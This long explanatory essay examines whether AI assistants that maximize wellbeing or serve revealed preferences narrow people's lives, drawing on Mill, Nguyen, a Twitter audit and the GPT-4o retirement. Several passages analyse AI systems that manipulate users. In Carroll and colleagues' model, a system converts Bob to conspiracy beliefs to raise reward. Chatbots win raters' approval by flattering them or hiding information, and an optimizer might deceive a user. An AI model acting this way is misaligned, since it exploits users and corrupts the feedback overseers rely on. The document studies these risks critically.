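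Their example is a website that ranks content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, but tell the system only about the first two. The site's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If none of the four can go below zero, a system that maximizes revenue and engagement, weighted equally, raises each to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and wellbeing to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The total rises at first, so early results could convince the designers that the system was working.

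An assistant that also plans someone's evenings could narrow her life more than one that only recommends a career. For example, it could replace an unmeasured hour of playing the guitar badly with an activity that improves her mood score.

#### Value capture

Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a measure, but measures can also change the people who use them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how someone with rich or half-formed values meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, which then comes to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen gives the example of a relative who went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends skipped the opera because it offered too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

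His larger example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as legal research or serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterward, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Schools that kept to a mission the formula didn't measure fell in the rankings and lost donations, and most gave up that mission. The rankings made both the schools and students' reasons for choosing between them more alike.

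Lena's assistant might ask her every Sunday to rate her week from 0 to 10 and show her the graph. Nguyen doesn't object to using such a number as a rough guide and reviewing it from time to time. But Lena might come to plan her weeks around the graph while still saying that she cares about music, which he calls application capture. She would then no longer be a check on the measure, because she would judge her life by the same number the assistant was raising.

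People often consent to value capture, and a Fitbit can help someone do what they already wanted to do, so Nguyen is undecided about whether value capture violates autonomy. His main argument is about whether the values suit the person. People find this out by living with values for a while and noticing whether they are absorbed or bored. Nguyen was miserable when he followed rock climbing's difficulty scale and tried ever harder climbs. He came to love the sport after he changed his aim to climbing elegantly. Institutions design their metrics to be easy to count and compare, and someone who adopts one unaltered skips this adjustment. The objection applies less to a life-satisfaction rating than to a step count, because Lena decides what goes into her 7. It applies more if a developer replaces her rating with a set of features that psychologists associate with wellbeing.

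#### Putting the missing goods into the measure

The obvious reply is to fix the measure. If variety and choosing for oneself are part of a good life, a sound measure would count them, and an optimizer would then protect them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some support for this approach. They show that in their model, a person who keeps revising the objective as conditions change can end up better off. They also show that it helps if the objective can refer to the full state of the world, because designers could then penalize large changes to things they had left out.

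However, an optimizer that counts autonomy as part of wellbeing still trades it off against everything else it counts. Say that deciding for herself is worth 0.3 points to Lena. The assistant leaves her alone if it expects her own choice to turn out 0.2 points worse than its recommendation, but steers her if it expects 0.4. As its predictions improve, the gap between its recommendations and her own choices grows, so if the weight on autonomy stays fixed, it steers her more often. Better personalization therefore makes this problem worse, even though it reduces the problem of thin information. A designer could give autonomy absolute priority, but then the system would not be maximizing wellbeing when the two conflicted.

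Autonomy is also hard to measure. The cheap way is to ask people whether they feel free to run their own lives. In *Brave New Nudge*, McCord argues that someone whose priorities are gradually moving to an AI system experiences this as becoming more rational. Such a person would rate their autonomy highly, and an optimizer could get that rating by producing only the feeling of freedom. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest testing people's decisions when the assistant is switched off, but this costs more and few users would enjoy it.

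Another difficulty is that variety in how people live is a feature of a population rather than of any one person's life. A system that adds up individual scores counts this variety only where it raises someone's own score. The designer could add a bonus for differences across the population, but the optimizer might then send someone on tour because the world was short of musicians, which is hard to describe as acting for that person's good.

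Laukkonen and colleagues, who want users and communities to set the goals, warn against treating wellbeing as one quantity to maximize. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* goes further, arguing that no outside agent could maximize flourishing because flourishing is something a person does. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed machines that aim to realize human values, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from behavior. The essay objects that behavior shows who people have been, while character develops in the gap between how they act and who they are trying to become. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped that behavior.

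This seems right about some goods, since nobody can be brave or learn the bass on Lena's behalf. But a system could still help, as a music teacher does, and the essay itself ends by recommending assistants that show people the paths they didn't take. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that a system could maximize the conditions for such goods but would still need some way to tell whether people were using them.

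Another reply is to optimize less. *Embedded Agency* points to quantilization, a 2015 proposal in which the system picks at random from the better part of a range of ordinary options instead of always taking the best. For Lena that might mean a random pick from the top tenth, by predicted score, of the careers that people like her usually enter. Users would end up in more varied jobs, and the system would be less likely to exploit flaws in the measure. But because the system starts from what people usually do, it would suggest touring about as rarely as people like her tour now, or not at all if touring scored badly.

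### Disuse of judgment

Even an optimizer with perfect information and a complete measure of wellbeing might leave people less able to run their lives. The classic source for this worry is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), whose third chapter is titled "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". Mill's case against blindly following custom rests partly on the point about knowledge that Sunstein takes up. Mill also argues that even if a custom is good and suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of that person's distinctively human qualities.

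Better data might answer the point about knowledge. Mill says a man can't get boots that fit unless someone makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and Sunstein's choice engines are meant to provide both a custom fit and a wide selection. But data can't give people practice at choosing. Mill thinks people use their perception, judgment and moral preference only when they choose, and that these powers grow with use, as muscles do. He grants that someone might be guided along a good path without using them, and asks what such a person would be worth as a human being.

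Mill calls it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and he wants the young to be taught the results of human experience. But he thinks adults should interpret those results for themselves. An assistant could tell Lena how forty touring musicians had fared and let her work out which of them she resembled. If it told her to take the job instead, it would leave her nothing to interpret.

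He argues separately that society needs variety, or "different experiments of living". Most experiments fail, but the few that succeed give everyone else something to copy. He also expects uniformity to reinforce itself, because people who rarely see unusual lives soon become unable to imagine them. His historical evidence is poor, consisting largely of a contrast between a diverse, improving Europe and a China that he thinks had stood still for thousands of years. But the argument doesn't depend on that evidence, because other people can learn from a failed tour even if it does the musician no good.

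In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville imagined guidance of this kind in *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*, a chapter of *Democracy in America*. He feared that democracies would produce guardians instead of tyrants. He pictured such a guardian as a mild, attentive power above a crowd of equal and similar citizens. It would work willingly for their happiness as long as it alone decided what that was. Unlike a parent, who prepares a child for adulthood, it would keep people in permanent childhood.

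In the chapter, Tocqueville thought freedom mattered more in small things than in great ones, because people who are directed in small matters every day gradually stop using their own will. An assistant that picks Lena's lunch, her route and her replies to friends might therefore do more harm than one she consults once about her career. He also doubted that consent would solve the problem. Citizens would console themselves that they had elected their guardians, but people who had lost the habit of governing themselves would choose badly. The same doubt applies to the opt-in modes and switchable roles that Anderson and colleagues propose, since a user has to keep enough judgment to know when to switch.

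The comparison is limited because Tocqueville describes a single state that imposes minute, uniform rules on subjects who can't leave. Lena can delete an app, and rival companies may give her different advice.

McCord uses both writers against Sunstein, though he accepts that choice engines would often get people better cars and pensions. Sunstein once observed that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge while its "music" is romantic, and McCord complains that Sunstein then addresses only the part about knowledge. McCord defines agency as the capacity to get what one wants, and autonomy as using one's own judgment to decide what to want. A choice engine can increase agency while reducing autonomy, and being able to opt out protects only agency.

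He describes how deference can reinforce itself. At first Lena compares the assistant's advice with her own view and defers because the advice is usually a little better. Deferring gives her less practice, so the gap widens and she has more reason to defer the next time. Each step is sensible, but by the end she has no well-formed view of her own to follow, even though she can still opt out. McCord adds that a manipulative engine would exploit the habit of trusting a good one. He also expects people who already deliberate well to use engines as tools while others hand over their judgment, making the ability to run one's own life more unequal.

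The ratchet works only if skills fade with disuse and advice replaces thinking more than it teaches it. McCord cites some early experiments on students and programmers, but deciding how to live may differ from schoolwork and coding. Lena could also use the time she saves on choosing insurance to think harder about music. Mill would count that as practice, though Tocqueville might reply that she would have lost the habit of thinking for herself by delegating smaller choices.

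#### The Whispering Earring

"The Whispering Earring", a short story that the blogger Scott Alexander posted in 2012 as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, removes most of these uncertainties by making the adviser perfect. The earring tells its wearer what would make her happiest, and its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself. It always begins by advising her to take it off, and if she ignores this, it never repeats it. It advises her on major decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfast, and eventually on individual muscle movements, which she learns to make without thinking. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following its advice, and they usually ended up rich, loved and surrounded by family. But when priests prepared their bodies for burial, they found that the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles reasoning, had wasted away. A sage who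 investigates the earring has it locked in a vault.

One early reader said she wouldn't care who was living such a successful life, as long as it was being lived. Alexander asked in return whether she would swallow a parasite that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived roughly the same life, only better. Another reader thought the wasted brain made the story too easy, because readers can see from it that something terrible has happened. He proposed glasses that make good choices look attractive, so that salad tastes wonderful and dishonest people look dishonest. The wearer sets their strength with a dial and always feels in charge. The glasses are closer to a choice engine than the earring is, and it is harder to say at what setting the wearer would have lost anything.

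In 2026, readers argued online about whether the earring's wearers lose anything. A defender of the earring pointed out that the story never describes a wearer whose values change. He argued that if the brain has wasted away but the same person still seems to love the same family, the memories and goals must now be in the earring, which makes it more like a prosthesis than a parasite. He compared it to the stimulants he takes for ADHD, which help him do what he already wanted to. He also read the opening advice as a fair warning to people who would see the process as death.

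Critics answered that the earring makes better decisions than its wearer would, so it isn't copying the wearer's. If the wearer would be happier with a different character, the earring would presumably supply one. One critic observed that a chess champion who copied a computer's moves would win more games but do less of the playing. Another reader was tempted to wear the earring at work but not while playing a favorite video game.

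The remark about the video game may be the most useful one for Lena, because people care more about making some decisions themselves than others. She might let an assistant handle her tax return but want to make up her own mind about the band, even if the assistant would choose better. Even if the defender is right that someone survives inside the earring, Lena can be right to refuse it for that decision. And if her judgment wasted away, she would be in trouble as soon as the adviser broke, became more expensive or began working for somebody else. This risk is missing from the story because the earring is infallible and permanent.

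#### Would a far-sighted optimizer keep people experimenting?

Supporters can reply that a wellbeing optimizer that planned far enough ahead would promote much of what Mill wanted. Statisticians call a similar situation the bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. If he always plays the one that has paid best so far, he may never discover a better one, so with many plays left he should sometimes try the others. By the same reasoning, an optimizer with many future users should steer some people into unusual lives to learn how those lives turn out.

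In the earlier illustration, the gains from this could far exceed the losses. Sending 10,000 randomly chosen people on tour would lose 5,000 points in total. If the optimizer learned enough from them to raise r from 0.05 to 0.2 for a million later users, those users would gain about 28,600 points in total. The share of people it steered toward touring would rise from 1.3% to 13.2%.

But the optimizer would experiment only as much as the value of the information justified. It would learn less from each further tour, and in a stable world it would eventually stop. It would also judge the results by its own measure. If touring does half a point of good that this measure misses, the 10,000 tours would show an average loss of half a point when the true average loss was zero, and the optimizer would underrate touring. Mill wanted people to decide for themselves when to try different ways of living,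 and to judge the results themselves. The optimizer would sometimes have to send Lena on tour for the benefit of strangers, against its own estimate of what was good for her. It would have to either tell her so and risk her refusing, or deceive her.

The assistant could also let her practice making decisions so that she chooses better later. Whether this raises her score depends on how often she will need to decide without it. If the assistant is unreliable or might be withdrawn, her judgment is a valuable backup. If it is always available and nearly always right, practice lowers her score now and adds little to it later. A better assistant therefore has less reason to preserve her judgment, unless the measure counts that judgment as good in itself.

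## Serving what people choose

One response to these problems is to stop measuring wellbeing and satisfy revealed preferences instead. The system would track what each person picks and help them get more of it, without relying on any view of what makes a life good. If Lena kept opening tour listings, it would find her tours. Companies already build recommender systems, the programs that select posts and videos for social media feeds, on roughly this basis.

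### The case for serving choices

Economists use the term "consumer sovereignty" for the idea that what people buy should determine what gets made. A bakery can bake rye bread because people buy it, without deciding what a good breakfast is. An AI that worked this way would not have to settle who has the standing to define flourishing, a question that Laukkonen and colleagues leave open.

Another reason to serve people's choices is that we may be wrong about what is good for them. Lena might turn down the firm because of how the partners spoke to their receptionist. Her refusal reflects that reason even though she couldn't have explained it and it appears in none of her data. Serving her choices as she makes them also avoids the mistakes a choice engine can make when it tries to separate her biases from her tastes.

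Variety should follow, because people want different things. In the earlier illustration with weak information (r = 0.2), a system that simply acted on people's own hunches would send 41.2% of them on tour, instead of the optimizer's 13.2%. The average score would be about 0.06 points lower than under the optimizer, but a defender of revealed preferences can reply that the score is the very thing people disagree about. (The economist Robert Sugden defends a related view that values people's opportunities whether or not their preferences are consistent.)

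*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) states that if people spend time on things in proportion to how much they value them, a system that maximizes the time they spend also gives them what they want.

The argument from variety is strongest for an assistant that waits for instructions. Most recommender systems instead predict choices from how similar users responded to similar items, and limited information is a problem for predicting choices too. Suppose 70 of every 100 people whose records look like Lena's would choose the office and 30 would choose the tour. A system that lists the most likely choice first will put the office first for all 100. If most people choose the top item, many of the 30 will end up in offices, even though nobody designed the system to favor office life.

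### What a choice reveals

In papers from 1973 and 1977, the economist Amartya Sen criticized inferring people's preferences from their choices. As the philosopher Étienne Brown recounts in *Recommended Selves* (2026), Sen argued that different states of mind can lead to the same action. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed that he bought another pack. The observer would need other evidence, such as a conversation with the smoker.

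Brown applies this to social media with the example of a user who skips one video and then watches another for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy videos like the second one and want more of them. Or the second video may just have been more eye-catching, and the user might have no preference, prefer the first kind, or think both are a waste of time and want something else. The user might have hated the second video and watched it anyway, or stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking. A system that records only watch time treats all six cases alike.

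Brown reproduces a simplified formula for scoring posts. It multiplies the probability that the user will like a post by 1, comment on it by 3 and share it by 10, then adds these together with points for expected viewing time. A post with a 30% chance of provoking Lena into a comment therefore earns 0.9 points for that, while a post with a 60% chance of a like from her earns 0.6. The formula also subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. Those deductions reflect somebody's judgment about quality, so a platform that uses them is already doing more than serving people's choices.

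Brown bases a deeper complaint on a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is about which desires to have or act on, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. Brown describes a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. Every day she goes to work, she gives an observer more evidence that she prefers law. An AI that served her revealed preferences would find her more legal work, and it could do the same to Lena a few years after she joined the firm.

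Some evidence suggests that such conflicts are common. Brown cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues offered people limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. In the experiment, 78% of participants set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Setting a limit is also a choice, as a defender of revealed preferences can point out, so the system needs some further principle to decide between the limit someone set on Sunday and the scrolling that person would do on Tuesday night.

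#### Can users train the system themselves?

Users might get around the problem by being careful about what they click. Shirali models this as a game in which a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive part decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximize the total time. Suppose Lena wants calm music while she works, but also likes a distracting singer. When she plays the singer, she listens for ten minutes on average, compared with four for calm music. If she always accepts both, the algorithm gets more listening time by offering the singer. Offering calm music gets more time only if she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time, because 40% of ten minutes is four minutes.

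Each time Lena refuses, she gives up some music she would have enjoyed, and the benefit comes later. Shirali finds that each type of user therefore has a critical planning horizon. Users who look further ahead than that can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its objective. The horizon can be long, but a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to show strong disinterest, shortens it considerably. So a company that wanted to serve people's considered choices could make them much easier to express. However, Shirali models users who know exactly what they want, which Lena does not.

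#### An audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared a feed based on behavior with what people said they wanted. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid each person's usual feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, while it collected the top ten tweets. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order, reporting among other things how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

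The chronological feed was a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Milli and colleagues mention that researchers often suspected YouTube's algorithm of leading people to extreme videos, until later studies found that many viewers reached those videos through subscriptions and links from other sites.

Even against this baseline, the tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed), were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen. But earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the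 site with the ranked feed, so a company that looked only at behavior would have concluded that users liked it better.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility but may have contained more content that agreed with the person's existing views, so a feed based on what people say they want could still narrow what they see. The audit covered only one platform in one month, and quick ratings of tweets are not the same as careful reflection. But it found a gap between people's behavior and their stated wants, even after accounting for whom they chose to follow.

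#### When behavior knows more than the person

Behavior can also reveal things people have not yet recognized about themselves. Brown tells how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". These recommendations, based on her behavior, showed her options she might never have seen if the services had offered only what she asked for.

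The same process can mislead people. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslims. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. But the system may have chosen the content only because of her neighborhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their suggestions and give users more control, but admits that too much control could prevent discoveries like House's.

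### When the system changes what people want

Finding out what people want is difficult, and an AI system can also change what they want. A change that would not have happened without the system is called preference influence. The most detailed analysis of it is *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The paper begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Alice chose to give both instructions, but the assistant can't follow both.

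Researchers usually model a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the action affects which state comes next. A reward function, which stays the same throughout, gives each step a number, and the system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total.

Carroll and colleagues model a person whose reward function can change. It depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change that state. The same action can therefore score well by the standards of one version of a person and badly by the standards of another. Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every version the person could become.

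#### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out wanting never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. By his original preferences, the system scores −100 each time it shows him one and 10 each time it does nothing. But seeing one turns him into a believer who always wants to see them. By his new preferences, the system scores 100 each time it shows him another and −100 each time it does nothing. If the system stops, he returns to his original preferences.

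Suppose the system scores every step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The totals are then as follows:

| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob yields a net gain from the third step, so a system that plans at least that far ahead will convert him. He objects at the start and would object to every later step by his original standards, but after the first step the system gives him exactly what he wants at the time.

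Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time use roughly this rule, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. More generally, they prove that a system that can permanently change a person's preferences will do so if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward per step after the change is higher than any it could achieve without the change.

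This matters for narrowing because Bob never loses an option and can stop watching whenever he wants. A system that served Lena's choices might gradually turn her into someone who likes office work, if such people are easier to please than people who like touring. Whether this would also make people more alike depends on whether the same wants are easiest to satisfy in everyone, which the model doesn't specify.

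#### Scoring by earlier or later preferences

One fix is to score everything by the preferences the person had at the start, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. This protects Bob if he starts out as a skeptic. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because if Bob is still a believer, he will repeat that he wants the theories. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns.

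Serving people's initial preferences can also lead a system to change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score every day at −10.

The remaining option is to wait until the end and ask whether the person is satisfied. People often judge better in hindsight, but this rule lets the system do anything the person will approve of at the end, even if they object along the way. Bob's system would convert him even if it had only one step, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots is close to this rule, since raters judge an answer after reading it, and a model can win their approval by flattering them or hiding information.

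#### Eight rules compared

In all, Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences should count:

| Rule | Whose preferences score the system's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Lock-in, or pursuit of an ambition the person has come to hate |
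| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | The system can't help people improve their preferences, and would still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system often has to do nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, with no planning beyond the next step | Influence that works in one step still pays, and the system is less capable |
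| Privileged | Those of one version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose the version, and the system may still change the person |
| Unanimous | Those of every version the person could become | The system often has to do nothing |

The myopic rule seems to solve Bob's case, where influence brought gains only from the third step, but it doesn't prevent clickbait. Clickbait gets a click immediately and makes the user distrust later recommendations, a harm that only a system with a longer view would take into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

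The privileged rule includes any attempt to find a person's true preferences by correcting for bias. It also includes coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to rely on what people would want if they knew more and thought further. The rule works well if the designers choose the right version of the person, but they can't identify that version by observing more choices, because each version chooses differently.

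The unanimous rule is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It requires every version the person could become to rate the system's policy at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This never leaves any version worse off by its own standards, which none of the other seven rules can guarantee. The rule also makes the system cautious. Bob's system would rightly leave him alone, but a single converted version of Lena could veto advice that every other version welcomed.

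They use an example to show why this is hard to fix. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energized she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both, and the unanimous rule leaves her on the couch.

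A defender of real-time preferences could say that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a believer. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a point for the old Bob is worth the same as a point for the new one, and that points can be added up over time. If the old Bob cared enough, perhaps he should have scored the first step at −10,000. But then the new Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

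Carroll and colleagues tested the eight rules on small invented examples, which prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. One could also object that Bob and Diana look identical only because the model leaves out something important, such as how each feels about being changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that including such feelings might help, though they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without any general theory, to help friends whose preferences change. Still, the results considerably weaken the revealed-preference view, whose appeal was that nobody would have to judge which wants deserve to be served. Someone has to make that judgment once the system can change what people want.

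### Holding people to their past

Lock-in could also affect whole societies. The Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns and records its user's values. As circumstances change, people gradually adjust their values, and each assistant updates its record. Because the record is partly out of date, the assistant's influence pulls the user back toward their earlier values.

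Suppose circumstances change at a steady pace. The model then implies that a user's values trail behind them by a fixed number of steps:

lag = (1 + a/u) / w

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, u is how fast the assistant updates its record, and w is how fast the user learns from circumstances. With the paper's default values (a = 0.1, u = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. If the assistant updated its record five times more slowly, the lag would be 120 steps.

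The effect compounds if institutions also respond to what people value. If they adjust at the same rate as individuals learn (0.05), society would change at half the pace that outside events alone would produce, even without any pull from assistants. With the default pull, it would change at a third of that pace. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because users who change slowly also slow down institutions.

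A user may not notice, because people in the model rely more on an assistant whose record matches their current values, even if those values no longer suit their circumstances. Lena's assistant, for example, could learn when she is 24 that she loves touring and still be finding her tours when she is 34, by which time she might otherwise have begun to want something else. If it learns only from her past preferences, it gives no weight to the ones she might develop.

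These results come from equations and simulations, not from data about real users. The model assumes that assistants pull people toward their past, so its results aren't evidence that they do. An assistant that told Lena about unfamiliar kinds of work might have the opposite effect. The model also counts it as a loss whenever people's values fall behind their circumstances, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

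They suggest that assistants should update faster and influence users less when users' values lag behind their circumstances. Faster updates need only recent data about the user. But to know that a user's values lag behind, the assistant would need to know which values suit the new circumstances. A designer who used revealed preferences to avoid such judgments would still have to make them.

### The dispute over GPT-4o

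In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. OpenAI (2026) said some users had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, although business and education customers could use it in custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page.

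According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI said it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day. That figure supports the decision if people's choices show what they want, but OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so it doesn't show how many others would have chosen it. The figure also amounts to 100,000 people for every hundred million users, and it doesn't measure how much they cared.

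Some of them cared a great deal. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report, found supporters still campaigning eight months after GPT-4o was withdrawn. One wrote that they were not stubborn, deluded or ill. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports similar protests in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire that model. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality.

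Low use is a commercial reason to withdraw a model, but wellbeing may be another. A model that tells people what they like to hear may be bad for them, and it may have helped create their attachment to it. If so, these users resemble Bob after his conversion, and their protests are weak evidence that the model was good for them. Their supporters could answer that people also become attached to friends and teachers by spending time with them, and nobody dismisses those attachments for that reason.

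The eight rules don't settle whether to retire GPT-4o. Real-time preferences favor keeping it for anyone who still wants it. Final preferences might favor retiring it if most people were glad a year later, though people who have moved on are less likely to post about it than the campaigners. The unanimous rule depends on what counts as doing nothing, which could mean leaving GPT-4o running or never having released it.

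China has explicitly used wellbeing as a reason to restrict AI companions. In *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, 姜 (2026) reports that rules in effect since July 15, 2026 prohibit AI services from flattering users excessively or inducing emotional dependence in ways that damage their real relationships, and ban virtual partners for minors. The same day, at least two major platforms removed the humanlike companions that users had created, including those of adults. Cheng Yu, a woman in her twenties who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, lost the companion she used to message when she finished work, close to one in the morning. Some users complained to the platforms or sued them.

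Cheng's nightly messages are consistent with the dependence regulators worry about, but also with the simpler explanation that she worked long hours and found the conversations comforting. Her choices alone don't show which explanation is right, or what she would have done with those evenings if the companion had never existed.

In October 2026, one of the GPT-4o campaigners proposed a compromise, asking OpenAI to release the retired model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but not its training data or methods. People who still wanted GPT-4o could then run it themselves, and OpenAI would not have to keep providing it. Nobody would have to decide whether their attachment to the model was good for them, but if it was harmful, the people it harmed most would probably be the first to download the model.

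## Serving what people would want on reflection

If someone has to decide which of a person's wants an AI should serve, the natural choice is that person, thinking clearly. An AI built on this idea would serve people's reflective preferences. It wouldn't show Bob conspiracy theories just because he now clicks on them, or assume Lena has made a decision because she hasn't opened her contract.

### Three versions of the idea

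Thaler and Sunstein wrote in *Nudge* that they wanted to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". They thought people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A choice architect who follows this standard works out what a person would have chosen under those conditions and makes that option easier to choose.

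In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) admits that the standard in his title is ambiguous. It is clear enough when people know where they want to go and need directions, and he thinks it also works when they want help with self-control. It is ambiguous when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterward. Thomas, for example, is deciding about an operation and would be happy with his decision whichever way he was nudged. Sugden (2016) complains that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves". One covers a wide range of nudges but no longer rules out paternalism. The other requires that people actually want the choice they are nudged toward, which is true in far fewer cases.

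The informed desire theories described earlier, also called full-information theories, are a more demanding version of this idea. Richard Brandt defended one in 1979 and Peter Railton another in 1986. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) summarizes Railton's view as the claim that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it. The double "want" matters because a fully informed Lena would already know what touring is like and have no reason to ask musicians about it, but she would want the actual Lena to ask.

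Shemmer argues that what Lena's informed self could reasonably want for her depends on what it could reliably tell her. An assistant that followed this version could not steer her toward the firm based on a pattern in its data that it could not explain to her.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to everybody at once. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought further, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, but only where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so a helper who knew this would give him box B. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement the more narrowly it would steer the future, which directly guards against narrowing.

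All three versions seem to stop the drift because they judge a life by the standards of the person living it. In the earlier example, the wellbeing measure left out half a point of good in touring. If Lena would care on reflection about having made something, a reflective standard counts that. An assistant would also gain nothing by persuading her to expect less from life, unless she would have approved of that while thinking clearly.

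### Telling a bias from a taste

To find out what Lena would choose without her biases, a system needs to know which of her leanings are biases. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call the usual method in behavioral economics "preference purification". The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes, and tries to satisfy them.

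They object that there may be nothing to reconstruct. In one experiment they discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and then said what they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

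Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a household picks the more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing, everyone can agree that the household would rather pay less. We can rank the tariffs by price without relying on anyone's opinion, but we have no similar way to rank careers.

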